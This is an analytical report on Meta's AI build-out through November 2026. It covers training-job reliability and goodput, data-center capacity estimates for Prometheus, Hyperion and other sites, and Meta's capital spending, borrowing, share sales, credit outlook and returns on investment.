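*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the timings Meta uses to plan its clusters. A training job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, and each save pauses training for 0.05 seconds. A fault occurs on average halfway between two saves, so the job loses about 125 seconds of work. Meta then needs 60 seconds to detect the fault and 6 minutes to restart the job, which brings the total loss to about 9 minutes per interruption.

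The table applies this loss to jobs of different sizes, at the later rate of 54,000 GPU-hours. It assumes that interruptions are the only cause of lost time.

| GPUs in one job | Time between interruptions | Share of time that is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.3 hours | about 95% |
| 50,000 | 65 minutes | about 86% |
| 100,000 | 32 minutes | about 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 minutes | almost none |

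Saving more often would not help much at 100,000 GPUs, because only 2 of the 9 lost minutes are spent repeating work. Saving once an hour would be much worse, because the job would usually be interrupted before it could save again.

These timings also help estimate the size of the Muse Wonder run. With one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours and 9 minutes lost each time, Meta could reach 85% goodput with at most about 46,500 GPUs. If the run used 100,000 GPUs, Meta must have reduced the average loss to about 4 minutes. Either result would be good, but they have different implications for how much larger Meta can make its next job.

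If Meta ran a million GPUs as a single synchronized job, the next interruption would usually come before the job had restarted from the last one. To reach 85% goodput, Meta would have to recover in about half a minute or make its machines almost 19 times as reliable. These figures support Kan's team. A million GPUs are much more likely to be useful as separate or loosely connected jobs. If Meta split them into ten jobs of 100,000 GPUs, each job would still stop about every 32 minutes, but the other nine would continue.

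Meta can also keep spare GPUs ready to replace broken ones. In the planning model of Quirk and colleagues, a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs works best with 8 of every 72 left idle. The working GPUs can use the power that the spares don't need, which makes them about 3% faster. The cluster does useful work for 68.5% of its total GPU time, counting the idle spares as lost. The share for the working GPUs alone is about 78%, still less than the 85% that Meta reports for Muse Wonder. The model describes a planned design and assumes more frequent faults, so it doesn't contradict Meta's figure.

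### How much of Prometheus is running

Meta describes Prometheus as "gigawatt-scale" and its first phase as complete, but neither description specifies how much power the cluster uses now. Epoch AI estimates this from satellite images, regulatory documents and the amount of cooling equipment visible beside each building. For the tents, it also had infrared drone video from August 31, 2026. Warm air was leaving the roof vents of four of the six tents in one group, or about two-thirds, which agrees well with the roughly 69% of the neighboring gas plant's capacity that was running.

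The table gives the estimates and forecasts of IT capacity in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, which the group last updated on October 2.

| Date | IT capacity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 76 megawatts | first buildings operating |
| January 18, 2026 | 368 megawatts | six buildings operating |
| August 31, 2026 | 471 megawatts | four tents added |
| November 30, 2026 (forecast) | 676 megawatts | eight more tents |
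| July 2027 (forecast) | 868 megawatts | three buildings owned by Vantage |
| third quarter of 2028 (forecast) | 1,022 megawatts | six more tents |

Part of Prometheus was running by 2026, as Zuckerberg had promised, but by this estimate it had less than half a gigawatt of IT capacity at the end of August. A site's total power is 20% to 50% higher than its IT capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. Even if the eight tents opened on time in November, the site's total power would reach one gigawatt only if its overhead were at the top of that range.

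The forecasts have also fallen. In January 2026, Epoch AI expected more than 1,360 megawatts by the end of the year, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). That figure may refer to total power and may include up to 319 megawatts in older buildings that the newer count leaves out, but 676 megawatts plus the highest overhead and all the older capacity would still fall slightly short of it.

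The delay comes mainly from electricity. Meta can put up a tent in three months, but twelve tents at the northern end of the site that looked finished by August 2026 still had no power. Six were waiting for a gas plant due to start in the autumn. The other six may have to wait until mid-2028 for theirs, though Epoch AI calls that date conservative.

Meta would need far more than one gigawatt to reach its target of a million GPUs. At 1.8 kilowatts each, a million GB200s would need 1.8 gigawatts of IT capacity. At Bernstein's estimate of 3.9 kilowatts of site power each, a million Rubin GPUs would need 3.9 gigawatts. These figures fit the report by Kan and colleagues that Meta has expanded its plans for Prometheus from about one gigawatt to more than three. Meta is still far from its GPU target, even though the first phase is described as complete. The 471 megawatts would power about 260,000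 GB200s, roughly a quarter of the planned number, or fewer of the newer GPUs, which use more power.

### Meta's other large sites

Hyperion in Louisiana had no computers operating by late November, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. In September, three of its nine main buildings were complete, a fourth had its roof, and the roofs of two more were nearly finished. Two others were at an earlier stage, and only the outline of the ninth was visible. Epoch AI expects all nine to be running by the end of 2028, when two of Entergy's new gas plants should be ready. Some buildings could open earlier if the existing grid can supply them.

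Kan's team listed five sites of at least one gigawatt that Meta was building in July 2026: Prometheus, Hyperion, El Paso, one in Iowa and one in Indiana. In Iowa, Meta is renting a one-gigawatt campus from a data center operator. Satellite images from May 2025 show an empty site, and a year later the full gigawatt was under construction. The table also includes the site Meta has announced in Alberta.

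| Site | Planned capacity | Operating in autumn 2026 | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta: about 1 GW in its original plan. Kan and colleagues: more than 3 GW | Epoch AI: 0.47 GW on August 31 | Epoch AI: 0.68 GW in November 2026, 1.02 GW in 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta: 5 GW | Epoch AI: none | Meta: about 2 GW by 2030, the rest by about 2032. Epoch AI: 1.12 GW at the end of 2028, 2.06 GW a year later |
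| El Paso, Texas | Meta: 1 GW | none, under construction | Meta: leases start in 2028 |
| Iowa | Kan and colleagues: 1 GW | under construction in July | no public date in their account |
| Indiana | Kan and colleagues: at least 1 GW | under construction in July | no public date in their account |
| Alberta, Canada | Meta: 1 GW | none, planned | not firm enough to count by year |

The planned capacities add up to about 10 gigawatts, or 12 with the larger version of Prometheus. These sums are approximate because some of the figures refer to IT capacity and others may refer to total power. Less than half a gigawatt of this was operating at the end of August.

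The table leaves out the GPUs in Meta's older data centers. Meta planned to have 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025, which would need about 2.3 gigawatts at 1.8 kilowatts each, a figure that is too high for the older models. Meta also rents capacity from cloud companies. Kan's team projected that Meta would have more AI computing in total by the end of 2026 than either OpenAI or Anthropic. But Meta uses a meaningful part of it to select posts and produce ads, not to train new models.

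Measuring capacity in gigawatts also understates how much computing the new sites will add. Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first two gigawatts to provide as much computing as 5.2 million H100s, older Nvidia GPUs it uses as a common measure. That would be more than twice Prometheus's current computing per gigawatt, because Hyperion will open later, with newer chips.

### What "tens of gigawatts" would require

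The table shows how much capacity Meta must add each year from 2027 to 2030 to meet Zuckerberg's target for this decade. He didn't specify whether the target includes Meta's existing data centers, so the table uses two starting points. One column counts only Prometheus, at its forecast 0.68 gigawatts. The other starts from 3 gigawatts, to allow for the GPUs in older data centers.

| Capacity at the end of 2030 | Yearly additions from 0.68 GW | Yearly additions from 3 GW |
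|---|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | 2.3 GW | 1.8 GW |
| 20 gigawatts | 4.8 GW | 4.3 GW |

If Zuckerberg meant total site power, the target is somewhat easier to reach. With 30% overhead, 20 gigawatts of total power would support about 15.4 gigawatts of computers, and Meta would need to add 3.7 gigawatts of IT capacity a year from the lower starting point.

Prometheus gained about 395 megawatts between mid-October 2025 and the end of August 2026, a rate of 0.45 gigawatts a year. To reach 10 gigawatts from the lower starting point, Meta would have to build about five times as fast, and to reach 20, almost eleven times as fast. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta was also building Hyperion and other sites that will open later. For comparison with the 20-gigawatt target, the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, which belong to many companies, have a combined IT capacity of 15.7 gigawatts.

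Ten gigawatts looks achievable. If Prometheus and Hyperion follow Epoch AI's forecasts and the four other sites each open with one gigawatt by the end of 2030, Meta will have about 7.1 gigawatts at these six sites. Meta's older data centers could bring the total to more than 9 gigawatts, and the planned expansion of Prometheus could raise it above 10.

The same list falls well short of 20 gigawatts. Even if Meta also finished all five gigawatts of Hyperion two years early, it would have about 14 gigawatts, including the larger Prometheus and the older data centers. Meta would need at least 6 more from sites not on the list, from expansions or, if Zuckerberg counts it, from rented capacity.

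Workers began clearing land at Hyperion in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the campus to reach its first gigawatt four years after that. Another campus on that schedule would have to start by the end of 2026 to count toward the target. Tents are faster to build. Workers began clearing land for the northern group at Prometheus in June 2025, and the first of those tents were due to open about a year and a half later. Meta could start similar projects in 2028 or early 2029 and still meet the target, if it can get the power.

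## Through November 2026: spending, borrowing and the dispute over returns

Meta's capital expenditure rose from $13.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it exceeded the cash that the company's business brought in.

### Capital expenditure and the 2026 forecast

Meta (2026) reported capital expenditure of $72.22 billion for 2025, just above the range of $70 billion to $72 billion that Meta (2025) had given investors two months before the end of the year. The quarterly figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Meta's releases, except those for the latest quarter, which come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026).

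| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 25.6 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

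Cash from operations hardly changed during 2026, so nearly every additional dollar of capital expenditure reduced free cash flow by a dollar.

Meta changed its forecast for 2026 three times:

| Date | Forecast for 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | $115 billion to $135 billion | investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs and the existing business |
| April 29 | $125 billion to $145 billion | higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data center costs for later years |
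| July 29 | $130 billion to $145 billion | narrower range |
| October 21 | $135 billion to $145 billion | narrower range |

Only the April increase raised the top of the range. Meta attributed it mainly to higher prices, so most of the extra money would not buy more equipment.

Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of the year. It would have to spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its October range and $59 billion to reach the top. The lower figure is 41% more than it spent in the third quarter and almost as much as it spent in the first half.

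These ranges cover only 2026. S&P Global Ratings expects Meta's capital expenditure to exceed $225 billion in 2027 and reach $252 billion in 2028, with little growth after that (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*). Meta could spend less, but contracts it has already signed require it to pay $121.4 billion in 2027, some of it for cloud services and other operating costs.

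### Building costs and legal costs

Lawsuits also hurt Meta's results in 2026. Meta (2026) reported that operating income fell 37% in the third quarter, to $12.99 billion, although revenue rose 26%. Its expenses included a $9.89 billion charge for an August settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, operating income would have been $22.88 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

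Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, fell from 40% to 20%. The settlement caused about three quarters of the fall; without it, the margin would have been 35%. The rest came from other expenses, such as salaries, cloud services and depreciation, which grew faster than revenue.

Free cash flow was $12.7 billion lower than a year earlier because capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion while cash from operations rose by only $2.8 billion. The settlement probably had little effect on free cash flow, because a company records such a charge when it agrees to pay, even if it pays years later. Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Spread evenly, that is $1.8 billion a year, or just over 1% of Meta's planned capital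 expenditure for 2026.

The second quarter followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Meta (2026) recorded $2.40 billion of legal charges and $1.18 billion of severance pay. Operating income fell 8%, but without those two items it would have risen 9%. Free cash flow fell from $8.5 billion to $0.8 billion because capital expenditure grew by $14 billion.

Meta may face a much larger legal bill. A New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in penalties hours before it published its third-quarter results. The penalties are for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. If it lost and had to pay the full amount at once, it would use cash that could cover about 60% of the cost of building Bernstein's one-gigawatt site.

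### Bonds, canceled buybacks and Reality Labs

Meta began raising money before its free cash flow turned negative. It received $29.9 billion from selling bonds in the last quarter of 2025 and another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, not counting the bonds that finance the joint ventures.

Meta still held much of the borrowed money. Its cash and securities rose from $44.4 billion to $90.3 billion over the same nine months, so in June they still exceeded its long-term debt. Separately, its restricted cash, which it must keep for a particular purpose, grew by $10.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

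Free cash flow also overstates how much Meta can add to its reserves. In the first half of 2026 it was $13.2 billion. Meta then paid $8.7 billion in taxes on shares that employees had received and $2.7 billion in dividends, which left less than $2 billion.

Meta also freed up money by stopping share buybacks. It spent $30.1 billion on them in 2024 and $26.2 billion in the first nine months of 2025, then bought no shares between October 2025 and June 2026. At the earlier rate, this saves about as much each year as one of Meta's bond sales raised, and Meta doesn't have to repay it.

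Meta is also moving money from Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. The division lost $19.2 billion in 2025. 杨 reported that Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. That reduction of $3 billion to $4 billion would cover less than 2% of the capital expenditure that S&P forecasts for 2027. Even closing the division and avoiding the whole $15 billion loss would cover only about 7%.

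Meta also laid off about 8,000 people in May 2026. If each cost the company $400,000 a year, the layoffs would save $3.2 billion a year, again a small sum compared with the cost of the data centers.

### The share sales and the new non-voting stock

On October 26, Meta launched share offerings of about $35 billion and outlined plans to sell up to $60 billion more (EconoTimes, *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More*, 2026). The combined $95 billion would be the largest stock sale in the company's history (Almazora, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, 2026).

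| Part of the plan | Amount | What investors buy |
|---|---|---|
| Depositary shares | about $12.5 billion | part of a preferred share that must later convert into common stock |
| Class A shares | $22.5 billion | ordinary shares with one vote each |
| Class C shares | up to $60 billion | shares without votes |

Meta offered the Class A shares through forward sales, in which a company agrees on terms now but usually issues the shares and receives the money later. The Class C sales are the least certain part. *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) includes them in the total, but Meta had not agreed on terms for them and didn't expect to start them before the first quarter of 2027.

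Meta will create Class C stock on January 19, 2027, and give shareholders one Class C share for every share they own, according to its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). This distribution raises no money. For example, if a company with 100 voting shares worth $10 each gives its owners 100 non-voting shares, the company is still worth $1,000, so each of the 200 shares is worth about $5. Selling 20 new non-voting shares would then raise $100 and reduce the original owners' stake to 91%, but they would keep all the votes.

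Zuckerberg controls about 60.6% of Meta's votes. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he told a special committee of the board he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. The committee met 33 times over eight months before it and Zuckerberg agreed on Class C shares. Holding companies under the Chan Zuckerberg name, which have 56.1% of the votes, then approved the plan in writing, so Meta held no shareholder meeting.

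The committee cited competition for investors' money as a reason to act quickly. It wrote that "timing is important to secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", and it named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies raising money for AI. It considered Meta's resources sufficient for current needs, but forecasts managers gave the board in May showed that Meta would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as fall 2026.

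The committee's concern is reasonable. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects technology companies' capital spending on infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut. Some investors have become more cautious. OpenAI reportedly cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion, and Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record after the company reported a second quarter of negative free cash flow.

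Meta is selling shares because it needs money, but that doesn't explain why most of them will have no votes. Gerut (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. Meta plans to raise $95 billion, less than a seventh of that.

Zuckerberg has personal reasons to prefer Class C. It preserves the size of his voting majority, and he could sell his own Class C shares without giving up votes, for example to pay a possible California wealth tax. An agreement with the company limits when he can sell them. Other investors lose little power in practice, because they already couldn't outvote him, but they have even less chance of stopping the spending if they come to think it is a mistake.

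### S&P's warning about Meta's credit rating

On October 30, four days after Meta launched the share sales, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA- credit rating, the fourth-highest on its scale, from stable to negative. A negative outlook means that S&P may lower the rating in the next two years, but not that it is considering an immediate cut, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). If S&P cut the rating by one step, lenders would still consider Meta a safe borrower.

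S&P's main concern was cash. It forecast that Meta's free operating cash flow, S&P's version of free cash flow, would be minus $22 billion in 2026, minus $71 billion in 2027 and minus $39 billion in 2028. S&P was also unsure how long Meta would keep spending so much.

S&P's forecast for free cash flow in 2026 is lower than Meta's own figures suggest. Free cash flow was $11 billion in the first nine months, so on Meta's measure the fourth quarter would have to be minus $33 billion to match the forecast. If capital expenditure for the year came to $140 billion, cash from operations would have to fall from $32.8 billion in the third quarter to about $21 billion in the fourth. S&P may calculate cash flow differently from Meta or expect large legal payments.

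The three shortfalls add up to $132 billion, but S&P's measure leaves out dividends and probably the taxes on employees' shares. Meta spent $23.7 billion on these two items in 2025. Three more years at that rate would bring the total to about $203 billion, which may be fairly close to the "hundreds of billions" in the managers' forecasts. The $95 billion of share sales would cover less than half of that total.

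S&P also looks at leverage, which is a company's debt divided by its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Meta's leverage was about 0.1 in 2025. S&P expects it to pass 1, the limit for Meta's current rating, as early as 2027. Leverage could reach 1.1 that year if Meta earns less from AI than expected, according to 金融界's *标普将Meta评级展望调至负面，维持AA-评级并称其AI创收能力弱于同行* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*, gives a forecast of 1.3 by 2028.

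Leases are a large part of this increase. S&P takes into account the $355.7 billion of leases that Meta has signed but that have not started, so renting buildings from partners protects Meta's credit rating less than the company's published debt suggests.

The agency's third reason was that Meta has fewer ways to earn money from AI than its competitors, which rent computing capacity to AI labs and other companies. Meta relies instead on better advertising and new products such as Muse. S&P found it "unclear when these revenue streams will generate material contributions that exceed their rising costs". Meta's plan to sell spare capacity could weaken this objection, but the plan had no definite timetable.

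S&P said it might lower the rating if it expected both leverage to stay above 1 and free operating cash flow to remain negative after 2028. Meta could therefore keep its rating through two years of heavy borrowing if its spending then leveled off and its revenue caught up.

The direct cost of a downgrade would be modest. If Meta had to pay a quarter of a percentage point more on $100 billion of new debt, its interest costs would rise by $250 million a year. The greater danger is that lenders lose confidence in several AI companies at once, just when Meta needs to raise the most money.

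### Is Meta on course to keep the $600 billion pledge?

S&P's forecasts also provide a test of Meta's $600 billion pledge of November 2025. The strictest reading counts only capital expenditure. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 and will spend about $140 billion in 2026, which leaves about $388 billion. If the pledge covers 2025 through 2028, as Susan Li described it, Meta must spend about $194 billion a year in 2027 and 2028. If it starts in 2026, that rises to about $230 billion a year.

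S&P's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 average about $239 billion a year, which would be enough for either version. But if "by 2028" means before 2028 begins and the count starts in 2026, Meta would have to spend $460 billion in 2027 alone, about twice what S&P expects.

These sums use Meta's worldwide spending, but the pledge covers only the United States. Meta's earnings releases do not separate US spending from spending abroad, so the next table assumes that either 10% or 20% of capital expenditure goes abroad. It uses S&P's forecasts for the later years and shows the total Meta would spend by the end of 2028.

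| What counts toward the pledge | Counting from 2025 | Counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure | $689 billion | $617 billion |
| Capital expenditure with 10% spent abroad | $620 billion | $555 billion |
| Capital expenditure with 20% spent abroad | $551 billion | $494 billion |
| 10% spent abroad, plus partners' money for Hyperion and El Paso | $653 billion | $588 billion |
| 10% spent abroad, plus US operating costs | about $1,000 billion | about $865 billion |

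Whether Meta meets the strict version depends on how much it spends abroad. If the count starts in 2025, Meta reaches $600 billion only if at least 87% of its capital expenditure is in the United States. Starting in 2026 raises that share to 97%, which is hard to reconcile with building a data center in Canada and running others overseas.

Counting partners' money makes a small difference, since the Blue Owl and BlackRock funds' shares of the construction budgets total about $33 billion. Even with that money included, Meta would fall just short in the version that starts in 2026 and assumes 10% of spending is abroad. Data centers that Meta rents from other companies could close that gap if they count.

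Salaries and other operating costs make a far larger difference. The last row uses MBI Deep Dives' estimate that three quarters of Meta's operating costs are in the United States. It leaves out depreciation, to avoid counting equipment twice, and the 2026 legal charges. On that basis, US operating costs were about $74 billion in 2025 and will be roughly $103 billion in 2026. The table keeps them at the 2026 level for 2027 and 2028.

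Under this broad definition, which is closest to Li's, Meta will have spent about $370 billion by the end of 2026 and will pass $600 billion during 2027, more than a year early. It could keep the pledge even if it cut capital expenditure sharply, so the pledge is demanding only if it covers infrastructure alone.

### Burry's warning about returns

Meta can keep the pledge and still waste the money. When Zuckerberg launched Meta Compute in January 2026, the investor Michael Burry predicted that the company's return on invested capital would "crash". Return on invested capital is a year's operating profit after tax divided by the capital that shareholders and lenders have put into the business.

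The ratio can fall while profit rises. If a company earns $40 a year on $100 of capital, its return is 40%. If it then invests another $100 that earns only $10 a year, its profit rises to $50, but its return falls to 25%. Meta's advertising business has long earned a lot from relatively little capital. Data centers require far more, and Burry is in effect predicting that they will earn much less on each dollar.

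Invested capital has several definitions. The calculation below uses shareholders' equity plus long-term debt and operating lease liabilities, minus cash and securities. By this measure, Meta's invested capital grew from $154 billion at the end of 2024 to $220 billion at the end of 2025 and $283 billion in June 2026. The table averages each period's opening and closing amounts. It assumes a 15% tax rate throughout because one-time changes in US tax law distorted the actual rates.

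| | 2025 | First half of 2026, at an annual rate | 2026, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $83.3 billion | $83.3 billion | $79.2 billion |
| Operating income without legal charges | no separate charge reported | $88.1 billion | $91.5 billion |
| Average invested capital | $187 billion | $251 billion | about $290 billion |
| Return on invested capital | 38% | 28% | 23% |
| Return without legal charges | 38% | 30% | 27% |

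The last column is based on the midpoints of Meta's October forecasts for revenue, expenses and capital expenditure, and on the assumption that invested capital reaches about $360 billion by the end of the year. It includes the $12.3 billion of legal charges that Meta recorded in the second and third quarters, but not the New Mexico penalty.

Burry was right that the return would fall. It drops by about 15 percentage points in a year, and the legal charges account for only about a quarter of that. Without them, it still falls by almost a third. But a 27% return is several times Meta's borrowing rate, so "crash" is too strong a word for the 2026 result.

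The return on the new capital alone looks much lower. Excluding the legal charges, Meta's after-tax operating income rises by about $7 billion in 2026 and its average invested capital by about $103 billion, so the additional capital earns about 7%. That is not much more than the 6.58% interest on the Hyperion bonds.

That 7% is unfair to Meta in one respect, because it counts money spent on unfinished buildings as capital although they earn nothing until they open. Hyperion, for example, had no computers running in late November. Any company's return falls while it builds this quickly, even if the projects later turn out well.

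The calculation is too favorable in another way, because Meta generally begins to depreciate buildings and machines only when they are ready for use. If Meta wrote off its $140 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 over an average of six years, the yearly charge would be about $23 billion, more than its total depreciation of $18.6 billion in 2025. Only part of that charge will appear in the 2026 results. The calculation also leaves out most of the capital in partner-owned buildings.

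Meta's return on invested capital will be harder to maintain in 2027. If S&P's forecast for capital expenditure is right, average invested capital will rise to roughly $450 billion that year. If operating income stayed at $91.5 billion, its 2026 level without the legal charges, the return would fall to about 17%. To keep the return at 27%, Meta would need operating income of about $143 billion, 56% more than in 2026. A fall from 38% to 17% in two years would justify the word Burry used.

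### Meta's reply

Meta disputes that its AI spending has yet to pay off. A spokesperson told Estrada that the spending was already producing stronger engagement and better returns for advertisers. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said when the third-quarter results came out. Investors seemed to agree, as Meta's shares rose more than 5% in late trading that day despite the negative free cash flow.

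Advertising provides Meta's best evidence of a return on its spending. Advertising revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, to $63.1 billion, as Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. The higher prices are consistent with AI making ads more effective, because advertisers will pay more for an ad that sells more. But prices can also rise when more advertisers compete for the same space, so the figures don't prove that AI was the cause.

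A comparison with 2025 also weakens Meta's argument. Advertising revenue grew 26% in the third quarter of both 2025 and 2026, so growth did not speed up even though capital expenditure nearly doubled. Sustaining that rate from a larger base is still an achievement, and it added $13 billion in revenue for the quarter, compared with $10 billion a year earlier.

The dispute depends largely on how much of its revenue growth Meta would have had without the AI spending. If Meta meets the middle of its forecast, its revenue will rise by about $55 billion in 2026. If the AI spending causes half of that increase, it would bring in about $28 billion a year, enough to cover $23 billion of depreciation on the 2026 investment but not much of the electricity and financing costs. If it causes only a quarter, the $14 billion would not even cover depreciation. Some of the 2026 investment will start earning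 only in later years, so it could still prove profitable even if it falls short at first.

AI could also lower Meta's costs. Meta said its Muse models processed content more cheaply in offline evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). These evaluations use stored data instead of the live service, so they show only potential savings.

The new AI products have produced much weaker financial evidence so far. Meta's apps earned about $1.1 billion from everything except advertising in the third quarter, 59% more than a year earlier. Even if all of it had come from AI, it would equal only about 3% of the quarter's capital expenditure. The third-quarter figures include no sales from the public release of Muse Wonder, which came in October. For the fourth quarter, Meta forecasts revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, 22% to 27% more than a year earlier, while its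 spending forecast implies that capital expenditure will more than double.
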